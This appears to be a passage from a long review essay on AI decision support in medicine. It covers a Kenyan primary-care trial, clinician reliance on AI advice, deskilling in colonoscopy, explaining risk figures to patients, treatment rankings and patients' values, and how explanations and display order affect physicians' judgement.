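Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), though this difference could be due to chance.

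The raw rates and the adjusted ratio point in opposite directions, which can happen when the groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 2,000 fail (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 fail (0.8%) | 20 of 2,000 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 68 of 3,000 fail (2.3%) | 60 of 3,000 fail (2.0%) |

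Patients do better with AI in each clinic but worse overall, because most of the AI group attended clinic A, where treatment fails more often for everybody. The Kenyan trial had this kind of imbalance because it randomised officers rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, and the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The imbalance is the most likely explanation for the reversal, though differences between individual officers may have contributed.

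The adjusted result corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves a modest one possible. The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers' method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

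Family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. Some of the difference may reflect better writing rather than better care, because clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference on more specific measures, such as the correct use of antibiotics for fever or the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

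### Fewer errors and similar outcomes

An earlier study of the same tool looks much more favourable. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to Penda clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, which amounts to one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

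Together, those two figures for treatment imply that the raters found an error in more than half of the visits without AI. Yet in the later trial, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. Most errors that reviewers count therefore seem to have no effect that shows up within two weeks. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says that many conditions seen in primary care clear up without much treatment, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. Other errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, cause harm long after a 14-day follow-up ends.

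Despite their different headlines, both studies found better-rated records and no clear change for patients. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could also be due to chance.

The two studies did differ in how hard Penda promoted the tool. Korom and colleagues found larger effects once Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it, whereas the trial added no incentives. Many clinicians in the trial's control group had probably also used the first version in 2024 and may have learned from it. Some of the earlier study's authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, the model's maker, but outside physicians rated the visits.

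### What clinicians did with red alerts

The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' choice about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Over-reliance can explain very few of those 716 unjustified choices. The panel rated only 42 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate and another 40 as neutral, so at least 634 of the unjustified choices concerned advice it considered sound. At least 289 of the 573 choices to take only part of the advice must have been unjustified, because clinicians fully accepted or fully rejected the advice in only 427 cases.

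The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. Its members had seen the model's advice, which could have anchored their opinions. They also worked from the record, while the clinician had met the patient and might have known, for instance, that the patient couldn't afford a test. Timing can also affect whether clinicians act on advice. When Penda tried running the model only as patients left for the laboratory or pharmacy, clinicians had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

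Still, clinicians would have needed many unrecorded reasons to account for 634 cases. They clearly made the decisions themselves, as the usual rule requires, but in the panel's view they often used the advice poorly. Because they often didn't follow it, the trial can't show how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed the advice more often.

### Consulting the system late in a shift

Clinicians can ignore a system more completely by never opening it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs, in a busy emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

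Physicians' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift also lowered the odds that a physician would open it by 28%. For example, if the odds fell at that rate throughout a shift, a physician with a 70% chance of opening it at the start would have a 39% chance after four hours and a 14% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue. That is a plausible explanation for a decline within a shift, although the department may also have been busier at certain hours. Fatigue doesn't explain a decline from one week to the next, because physicians start each shift afresh. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which cases the system helped with. They were choosing when to use it, since the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

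In the pathology experiment with a countdown, rushed experts moved further towards the software's estimate, which was already on the screen. In the emergency department, physicians had to retrieve the output themselves. Pressure may therefore increase reliance on advice that is already visible and reduce the use of advice that takes effort to obtain. If so, physicians will be least likely to open a decision-support system when they are tired and perhaps most likely to need it.

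### Loss of skill

Physicians who regularly use a system may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

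All 19 physicians had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. A fall of six percentage points within three months is surprisingly large for such experienced physicians, so other explanations deserve a close look.

The share of men rose from 38% in the earlier period to 45% in the later one, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. A more serious possibility is that staff chose which later patients were examined with AI. Zhou points out that it is unclear whether this was left to chance alone. If higher-risk patients tended to get the software, the others would have had fewer adenomas to find. The study also didn't report how long physicians spent looking, and physicians find less when they look more quickly. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and these matter more for cancer.

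An experiment that Zhou cites suggests a possible mechanism. Physicians' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used detection software, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. In a letter in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that physicians may instead shift their attention to other parts of the task, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues see no harm in that so long as hospitals make sure physicians can still manage when the software fails or misleads them. Budzyń and two co-authors reply that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

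If the loss is real, it also affects how to read trials of the software. Suppose physicians found adenomas in 28% of patients before they had AI, and now find them in 28% with it and 22% without it. A trial comparing detection with and without AI today would show a six-point gain from the software, although patients would be no better off than before AI.

Later studies are more reassuring, but they don't rule out a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 physicians in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

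| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced physicians | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced physicians | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the margin of error for the experienced physicians includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the one in Poland. These physicians also found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

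The Polish physicians were also still using AI in some of their examinations when the researchers measured their unaided detection, while the Norwegian physicians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, physicians might recover their unaided skill during a software failure that lasts months, but they are less likely to during one that lasts an afternoon.

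A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues looked at physicians who continued to perform colonoscopies both with and without polyp-detection software. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), which describes 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 physicians, reports that those with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided examinations, while those with low rates showed no significant change. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that examinations without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, and suggests that the software distracts physicians with trivial growths. That is possible, but the study didn't assign patients at random, and an invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook. A difference that large may mean that more patients in the group without AI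 had cancer to begin with.

Beginners, who have no established skill to lose, may fail to acquire one when they train with AI. However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI had better results in later colonoscopies. Their retrospective study included only six physicians, so differences in individual talent could easily account for the result.

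The Kenyan clinicians may also have learned from their tool. In the study by Korom and colleagues, clinicians who had AI Consult went from getting a red first output in 45% of visits to getting one in 35%. They may have become better at the work, or only at writing notes that the model doesn't flag. Testing them without the tool would help show which. If they did improve, one reason could be that AI Consult comments on what a clinician has already written, whereas detection software can mark a growth before the physician has noticed it.

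## Explaining a probabilistic result to a patient

The studies so far follow an output only as far as the clinician. The patient also makes a choice, and usually learns of the output only through the physician. A physician can describe a 14% risk as "a positive test", "a slightly raised risk" or "14 people in 100", and each description may lead the patient to a different choice. The physician also needs to know how the patient feels about the possible outcomes, because the treatment threshold depends partly on those feelings.

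### Sixteen people in 114

In this invented example, a family practice uses software that looks for bowel cancer in people with bowel symptoms. Of 1,000 such people, 20 have cancer, and the software flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 people who don't have cancer. So 16 of the 114 people flagged, or about 14%, have cancer.

The developer could truthfully call this system 90% accurate because it is right about 898 of the 1,000 people, but most of those 898 are healthy people it didn't flag. A system that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate and would find no cancers. A flagged patient who hears "90% accurate" will probably think they have a 90% chance of cancer, which is more than six times the actual chance.

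Counts like these are natural frequencies, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines as frequency counts that preserve base rates. They start from everyone and keep track of how many people have the disease. The same calculation with percentages uses Bayes' rule:

0.02 × 0.80 / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14%

The percentages are harder to handle because each is a share of a different group: 2% of everyone, 80% of those with cancer and 10% of those without. In the natural-frequency version, every number is a count of people from the same 1,000.

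Unflagged patients also need an explanation. Of these 886 patients, 4 have cancer, or about 5 in 1,000. That is reassuring, but someone whose symptoms continue should still come back.

### What 14% means for one person

The patient either already has cancer or doesn't, so the 14% describes a group, people with bowel symptoms whom this system flags. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, points out that the wording "X out of 100 people like you" specifies a comparison group. But "like you" covers only the features the system records. If those are age, symptoms and blood tests, the group includes people with very different diets and family histories.

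Every patient belongs to many groups, and no rule determines which one is correct to use. For example, 20% of flagged people over 70 might have cancer but only 10% of flagged women, and a flagged woman of 72 is in both groups. People in a narrower group, such as flagged women over 70, are more like her, but there are fewer of them, so the group's figure is less certain.

A flagged patient's risk also depends on the setting. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, the same system would flag 160 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800, so a flagged patient's risk would be 67%. If the system also gives each patient a well-calibrated probability, the physician should use that, because the 14% is an average over everyone above the cut-off, which may include one person with a 4% risk and another with 50%.

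The figure is also uncertain. If it comes from a single study with 114 flagged people, the data are compatible with values from about 9% to 22%. That range applies only if the patients in the study resemble those in the practice.

### When to adjust the figure

A physician has good reason to adjust the figure when they learn something the system didn't take into account. If a patient had a clear colonoscopy abroad last year and the record omits it, the risk is much lower than 14%. If the record contains a mistake, such as the wrong age, it is better to correct it and run the system again, so that nobody has to guess how much the mistake changed the figure.

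Odds make it fairly simple to update a risk with new evidence. The odds of cancer for a flagged patient are 16 to 98. Suppose a further finding is three times as common in flagged people with cancer as in flagged people without it, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. If the patient has the finding, multiplying the odds by 3 gives 48 to 98, a risk of 33%.

Physicians risk counting evidence twice because most published likelihood ratios don't come from people a particular system has already flagged. A physician may notice that the patient looks pale, a sign of anaemia, and raise the estimate. But if the system used the blood count, the 14% already reflects the anaemia. Radiologists made the same mistake when they treated an AI system's reading of an X-ray as separate from their own.

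A second test can repeat the first one's errors. Suppose a stool test for hidden blood also detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 10% of people without cancer. If its errors are unrelated to the system's, about 13 of the 16 flagged people with cancer will test positive, along with about 10 of the 98 without it. The risk after a positive stool test is about 57%. But many of the people the system wrongly flagged may have bleeding haemorrhoids, which can cause both anaemia and a positive stool test. In the extreme case, all 114 flagged people test positive and the risk stays at 14%.

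Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students a problem involving two positive tests with independent errors. Only 5% solved it with natural frequencies and 11% with odds. Physicians probably shouldn't attempt such calculations in their heads during a consultation. When a new fact comes up, they can check whether the system already uses it or something closely related. If it doesn't, they can tell the patient that the risk is somewhat higher or lower than the system shows, without inventing a precise new figure.

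### How well clinicians estimate and explain risk

Clinicians have long found it difficult to interpret even one test result. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive screening mammogram at 70% to 80%, when the correct answer was 7.8%. It also describes AIDS counsellors who advised clients at low risk of HIV. Most of the counsellors assured clients that false positives never occur, and half said a positive result made infection absolutely certain.

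Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them physicians in training. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, the practitioners' median estimate of the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, while the evidence-based range was 3% to 9%.

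They overestimated her risk before taking the mammogram into account. Their median estimate was 5%, when the actual risk is 0.2% to 0.3%. Anyone who started at 5% and weighed the mammogram correctly would arrive at a risk between 41% and 63%. A well-calibrated score could prevent this kind of error because it accounts for how common the disease is.

A score would not prevent the other error in the survey, mistaking a property of the test for the patient's risk. In one question, 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case and correctly clears 95% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, it therefore flags one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease, but the median answer was 95%. A physician who makes this mistake could easily tell the flagged bowel patient that the risk is 90%.

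Training can help. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists the mammogram problem in percentages, and 21% solved it. After the gynaecologists learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies, 87% solved it, according to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*.

Without training, natural frequencies alone help much less. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. In the experiment by Schulz and colleagues, 36% of students solved the one-test problem with natural frequencies. Most patients would presumably fail too if a physician gave them only the 20, the 16 and the 98. The physician or the software should do the calculation and give the patient the answer.

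### Formats that help patients

The most thorough evidence on how to present a probability to a patient comes from *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025), which draws on 1,119 findings from 316 papers. It reports strong support for icon arrays, such as a grid of 100 small figures with 14 coloured in. Using the same denominator throughout also helps, so a physician should compare 140 in 1,000 with 5 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 7 with 1 in 220.

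The evidence also supports avoiding "1 in X" figures, probabilities in words alone and relative risks, since these can make a risk or a benefit seem larger than it is. In the bowel example, flagged patients are seven times as likely to have cancer as the average patient with symptoms, and 31 times as likely as unflagged patients. Both figures are correct, but a frightened patient who hears only these won't learn that 86 of every 100 flagged people don't have cancer. Words can also make a risk sound too small. In *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks*, Okahata (2025) reports that experts in medical decision-making warn that a phrase such as "rarely risky" may mislead patients who don't also get a number.

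People differ in which charts they prefer. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised survey, people preferred an icon array of 100 human figures and read it correctly most often. But participants in workshops for *Communicating the risk of psychiatric in-patient or enhanced community care in dementia* often found icon arrays confusing, and preferred a ring-shaped chart with the percentage in the middle. The workshops recorded what people preferred, which may differ from what they understand best. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues conclude that no format is best for every situation. They also think more research is needed on how to convey uncertainty, such as the range from 9% to 22%.

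Researchers know less about risk scores calculated for an individual patient. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, a scoping review, found professionals who thought personalised scores would support shared decisions, but no study of whether such scores improved patients' understanding or changed their choices. A trial in real consultations could test understanding by asking patients afterwards what their score meant.

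### Whose values rank the options

A patient who understands the probabilities may still want to know which option is best. Software that ranks treatments can answer that, but its ranking has to give some results more weight than others. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survive without the disease returning. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objected that individual patients' values didn't drive the ranking, and that physicians and patients might not notice that it involved values.

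Suppose treatment A gives an average of 30 months without cancer but leaves the hands permanently numb, while treatment B gives 27 months without that effect. A ranking by time without cancer puts A first. A patient who cares most about playing the piano might prefer B, but would have to argue for the option already ranked second. McDougall called for "value-flexible" systems, which would take the patient's priorities into account before ranking the treatments.

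Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that software could handle the variety of patients' values better than overworked oncologists can. Di Nucci also distinguishes Watson's evidence-based advice from the decision, which the physician and patient then make together. Physicians have always been able to sway patients by how they frame the options, so the problem isn't new. Di Nucci suggests that putting the patient's views into the calculation might do harm by making the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

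The concern about mixing facts and preferences in one number is fair, but a ranking by survival isn't purely medical either, because it assumes that three extra months matter more than keeping feeling in the hands. Software could address both concerns by setting out the expected results of each treatment without ranking them, and letting the patient say what matters before anyone names a favourite. This would take longer than reading from a ranked list.

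Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose a way to test how a ranked list of treatments affects patients. Researchers already judge decision aids (leaflets and programs that help patients choose) partly by value-congruence, which is how well patients' choices match what they say they care about. A trial could compare value-congruence with and without a ranked list. If pianists chose treatment A more often after seeing it at the top, McDougall's worry would be justified, even though the list was only advice.

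### When nobody can explain the score

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch see black-box AI as a different obstacle to shared decisions, because nobody can usefully understand its calculations. They assume that AI systems will eventually be more accurate and better informed than any physician, so that physicians ought normally to follow them, and that many of these systems will be black boxes. In patient-centred medicine, physician and patient should deliberate with shared information, but a physician can't give a patient the reasons for a black box's recommendation.

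In their example, a neural network gives a patient named Mary a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. The network uses hundreds of variables, and researchers can't explain why those variables predict the disease. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her physician can only cite the network's record of accuracy. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts above the hormonal treatment Mary would prefer, and her physician can't tell her why the hormonal treatment scores so badly.

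Bjerring and Busch consider an objection from the philosopher Alex London that much of medicine is already opaque. Physicians prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons. They answer that a physician can at least say who took part in a drug's trials and how they fared, which partly answers some "why" questions. By contrast, a network's hundreds of variables may not form any pattern that makes sense to people.

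This answer seems to underrate what a physician can tell Mary. Researchers can test a black box on patients just as they test a drug, and report who took part and how often the predictions came true. Gerdes argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can provide much of the explanation that shared decisions require. If the network is well calibrated, the physician can say that about 92 of 100 women with Mary's score develop this cancer.

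Validation doesn't show what causes Mary's risk, and sometimes she needs to know. If it comes from an inherited mutation, her sister should consider a test, and if it comes partly from alcohol, Mary could drink less. A simple score that anyone can read may not show the cause either, because a feature can predict a disease without causing it. But an opaque system is a disadvantage when Mary is choosing between treatments. If the physician knew that the hormonal treatment scored badly only because older women often stop taking it, Mary could reply that she would keep taking it.

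### Patients as fellow reasoners

Mary's reply would correct the prediction itself, not just state a preference. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a 2024 article, argues that patients should have this role more often. It draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea that people who reason together are "fellow workers", each open to the other's questions and claims. On this view, the patient helps to judge whether the output is right as well as supplying preferences, which is the patient's usual role in shared decision-making.

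A patient needs no medical training to ask "What else could it be?" The question makes the physician give a reason for relying on the software, and the physician may then notice that there isn't a good one. Patients also know things about themselves that a prediction can get wrong. The article gives the example of programs that predict which patients will misuse opioids. A physician who believes the score over the patient may deny pain relief to someone who needs it.

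The article answers three objections to this proposal:

- It may be too ambitious, since some patients are too ill to take part. The reply is that early forms of shared reasoning already exist in medical practice, and that what it requires can be interpreted so that it fits together with other concerns, such as efficiency and accuracy.
- It is vague. The article accepts this, because a screening visit and an operation call for different arrangements.
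- It may burden patients with responsibility. The reply is that inviting someone to give and question reasons doesn't make them liable for the result.

The main weakness is the evidence for the hope that patients' questions will reduce automation bias. The article acknowledges that earlier attempts to make users of decision-support software more accountable had little success, but suggests that a live conversation creates a different kind of pressure. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by having actors play patients who either do or don't question wrong advice.

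### Whether to tell patients about the AI

Patients can question an output only if they know about it, and most seem to want to know. EMARKETER cites a 2024 Deloitte survey in which 80% of people wanted to be told how their doctor uses AI in their care.

Telling patients that a physician uses AI can reduce their trust. In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 US adults mock advertisements for a family physician. Any mention of AI, even for administrative work, lowered the physician's ratings for competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and made participants less willing to book an appointment, according to Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians less when they mention AI, study shows*. The effect may be smaller for a physician the patient already knows, because someone reading an advertisement has little other information to judge by.

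Patients' trust also depends on how the physician uses the AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye specialist. Participants rated their trust in the decisions at 5.28 out of 7 when the physician used no AI and 5.37 when AI only highlighted features of the images. When it also suggested a diagnosis, trust fell to 5.00. Their willingness to follow the physician's advice didn't change significantly.

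In a second experiment with 570 people, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust only if the physician looked at it alongside the images. When the physician assessed the images first, trust was about the same as with the highlighting. Many participants feared that a wrong suggestion would sway the physician, and the experiments with planted errors show that this fear is reasonable. The participants averaged about 25 years old and were imagining an illness, so older patients who are actually ill may react differently.

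Other research suggests what a physician might say besides "I used AI". Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, describes an experiment with 3,000 US adults in which the AI's performance affected trust more than anything else, although a clinician's presence also helped. epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026) reports that patients may be more comfortable when the benefit is clear, the physician explains the AI's role and the clinician remains responsible for the decision.

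None of this shows whether disclosure makes real patients healthier or more likely to accept good advice. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on whether it raises trust. If a physician recommends a colonoscopy because of an algorithm's flag, a patient who doesn't know about the flag can't ask how often it is wrong. The case is weaker when software only tidies the physician's notes or a drug check finds nothing. A reasonable rule would be to tell patients whenever the output affected the recommendation.

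Sometimes the patient brings the AI's answer to the physician. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which people became less certain about medical advice when an AI system disagreed with the doctor, especially if they believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. A physician who simply dismisses a chatbot's answer may leave that doubt in place.

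Asking what the patient typed into the chatbot is probably more useful. The chatbot may have lacked a test result, or the patient may have told it about a symptom that never came up in the consultation. If the chatbot's answer matches that of the clinic's system, the match may add little evidence, because both may have used the same symptoms and blood tests.

### A sample explanation

For the flagged patient with bowel symptoms, the physician might say:

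> "We use a computer program that checks people's age, symptoms and blood tests for signs of bowel cancer, and it has flagged you. That doesn't mean you have cancer. Out of 100 people with symptoms like yours and this result, about 14 have bowel cancer and about 86 don't. The true number could be nearer 10 or 20, because the study behind it was fairly small. The program only uses what's in your record, so please tell me if a close relative has had bowel cancer, or if you've had your bowel examined somewhere else. I've been through your results myself, and I recommend a colonoscopy, where a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera. The preparation is unpleasant, and there's a small risk of bleeding or damage to the bowel. How do you feel about that? And could you tell me in your own words what the result means, so I can check that I've explained it properly?"

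## Can presentation protect independent judgement?

In the German experiments, a suggested diagnosis did not reduce patients' trust if the physician had assessed the images first. Designers have proposed the same order, along with other changes to the display, to stop physicians from following wrong advice.

Physicians can avoid all of a system's wrong advice by ignoring it, but they then lose its correct advice too. Suppose a physician and a system disagree about 100 patients, and the system is right about 80 of them and the physician about the other 20. The physician accepts 60 of the 80 right suggestions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and ends up with 70 correct diagnoses. If a stern on-screen warning halves both kinds of acceptance, the physician follows only 5 wrong suggestions but also only 30 right ones, and ends up with 45 correct diagnoses. To improve judgement, a remedy has to make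 physicians reject more of the wrong advice while still accepting the right advice.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A physician who records a diagnosis before seeing the software's output judges the evidence independently and can then see whether the software disagrees. If the output comes first, the physician may never find out that they would have answered differently. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite research in which making people commit to their own answer first reduced over-reliance.

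Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Everyone answered twice, but some gave their first answer before seeing the AI's prediction and others gave it after. The two groups' final answers were about equally accurate, but seeing the AI first seemed to increase the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when an LLM explained the prediction. Because the physicians were split into eight experimental groups, that is a difference of about four people.

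*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) found that clinicians reading prostate scans followed the AI more when they saw its decision in advance. These clinicians were less accurate than the AI alone because they relied on it too little, so following it more could have made them more accurate. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw a fairly accurate AI's answer first did slightly better on the final diagnosis.

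Wrong advice can still mislead people who have already made their own judgement. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants interpreted each examination before they got the AI's feedback. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. By the break-even formula for fallible advice, the feedback would still have helped participants on average unless the AI was wrong in more than about 74% of cases. The study had no group that saw the AI's output first, so this benefit can't be attributed to the order.

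If recording an opinion takes an extra 20 seconds per image, a radiologist with 90 images to read loses half an hour. Physicians may also defend the answer they have committed to. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped when they arrived before physicians had formed a hypothesis but did little good afterwards. Drug-interaction alerts always arrive after the physician has chosen the drug, which may be one reason physicians override so many of them.

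Having clinicians judge first therefore seems best suited to quick, narrow questions they can answer well alone, such as how suspicious a mammogram looks. For a puzzling illness, an early list of possibilities may be worth the anchoring it causes. Even if recording first answers changes nobody's mind, it lets a hospital count how often its physicians accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

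### Explanations

An explanation could expose a mistake. If software reports pneumonia but highlights the patient's shoulder, the radiologist knows something has gone wrong. But an explanation is also an argument for the answer, and a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

Early studies tested visual explanations. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm (recounted in *AI Consilium*, 2026). Later studies have mostly tested written explanations.

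Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without an LLM, and the rest saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. The table shows ranges because the researchers counted sound and faulty explanations separately.

| Format | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
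| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw an LLM's step-by-step reasoning were 12 points more accurate than those without an LLM. They also followed more correct advice than those who saw only a diagnosis, and about as much wrong advice, as one would expect if seeing the reasoning helped them judge the advice.

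There are two reasons to doubt that step-by-step reasoning protected the radiologists' judgement. First, the format also changed GPT-4's answers, which were wrong in four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the bare diagnosis and seven with the ranked list, so the radiologists faced errors in different cases depending on the format. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases in which GPT-4 did equally well in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Second, the radiologists don't seem to have checked the reasoning very closely, because they followed correct diagnoses about as often when GPT-4's reasoning was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%).

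The result for ranked lists is more worrying because many diagnostic systems produce them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians see a list of five diseases as complete and so stop looking for others.

Products such as OpenEvidence offer citations instead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician first answered 16 written questions alone. They then saw an LLM's answer to each question with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

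Whether physicians followed the LLM's advice depended heavily on whether they thought a cited passage supported it. When they had been wrong and the LLM was right, they adopted the right answer 77% of the time if they saw support and 34% of the time if they didn't. When they had been right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their answer 35% of the time if they saw support and 92% of the time if they didn't.

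The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't vary the citations at random, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the passages. Still, physicians accepted both right and wrong advice more often when the passages seemed to support it.

Trusting the citations was usually sensible, however. When a passage seemed to support the LLM, the LLM was right and the physician wrong 121 times, while the physician was right and the LLM wrong only 23 times. The danger is a passage that covers the right disease but lacks the fact needed to settle the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing software that shows the physician whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

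In a more optimistic result, Xu and colleagues report that wrong predictions hardly affected primary care physicians, whatever explanation came with them. But without AI, these physicians had named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases. They had few correct answers to give up, so the result is weak evidence that they resisted bad advice. In an easier task, 623 members of the public had more correct answers to lose. Predictions with an LLM's explanation raised their accuracy by 13 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21 when it was wrong, compared with 9 and 15 points for predictions alone.

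Explanations may also make no difference to accuracy. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) found that AI recommendations made referral decisions more accurate, but adding either of two kinds of explanation did not significantly improve accuracy further. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the same for a non-medical reasoning task, in which people got 25% right alone and 54% to 61% with AI, whether or not they saw explanations, heatmaps or probabilities.

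### Confidence signals

A confidence signal indicates how far to trust an answer. It can describe the system as a whole or the case at hand. A figure for the whole system, like the stern warning, can make a physician more or less trusting in general, but a physician who learns that a system is right 90% of the time still doesn't know which tenth of its answers to reject.

General information can still correct a false impression. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 university students acted as clinicians and classified tissue samples. One group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third learned neither. Warning participants about errors reduced how much of the AI's bias they picked up.

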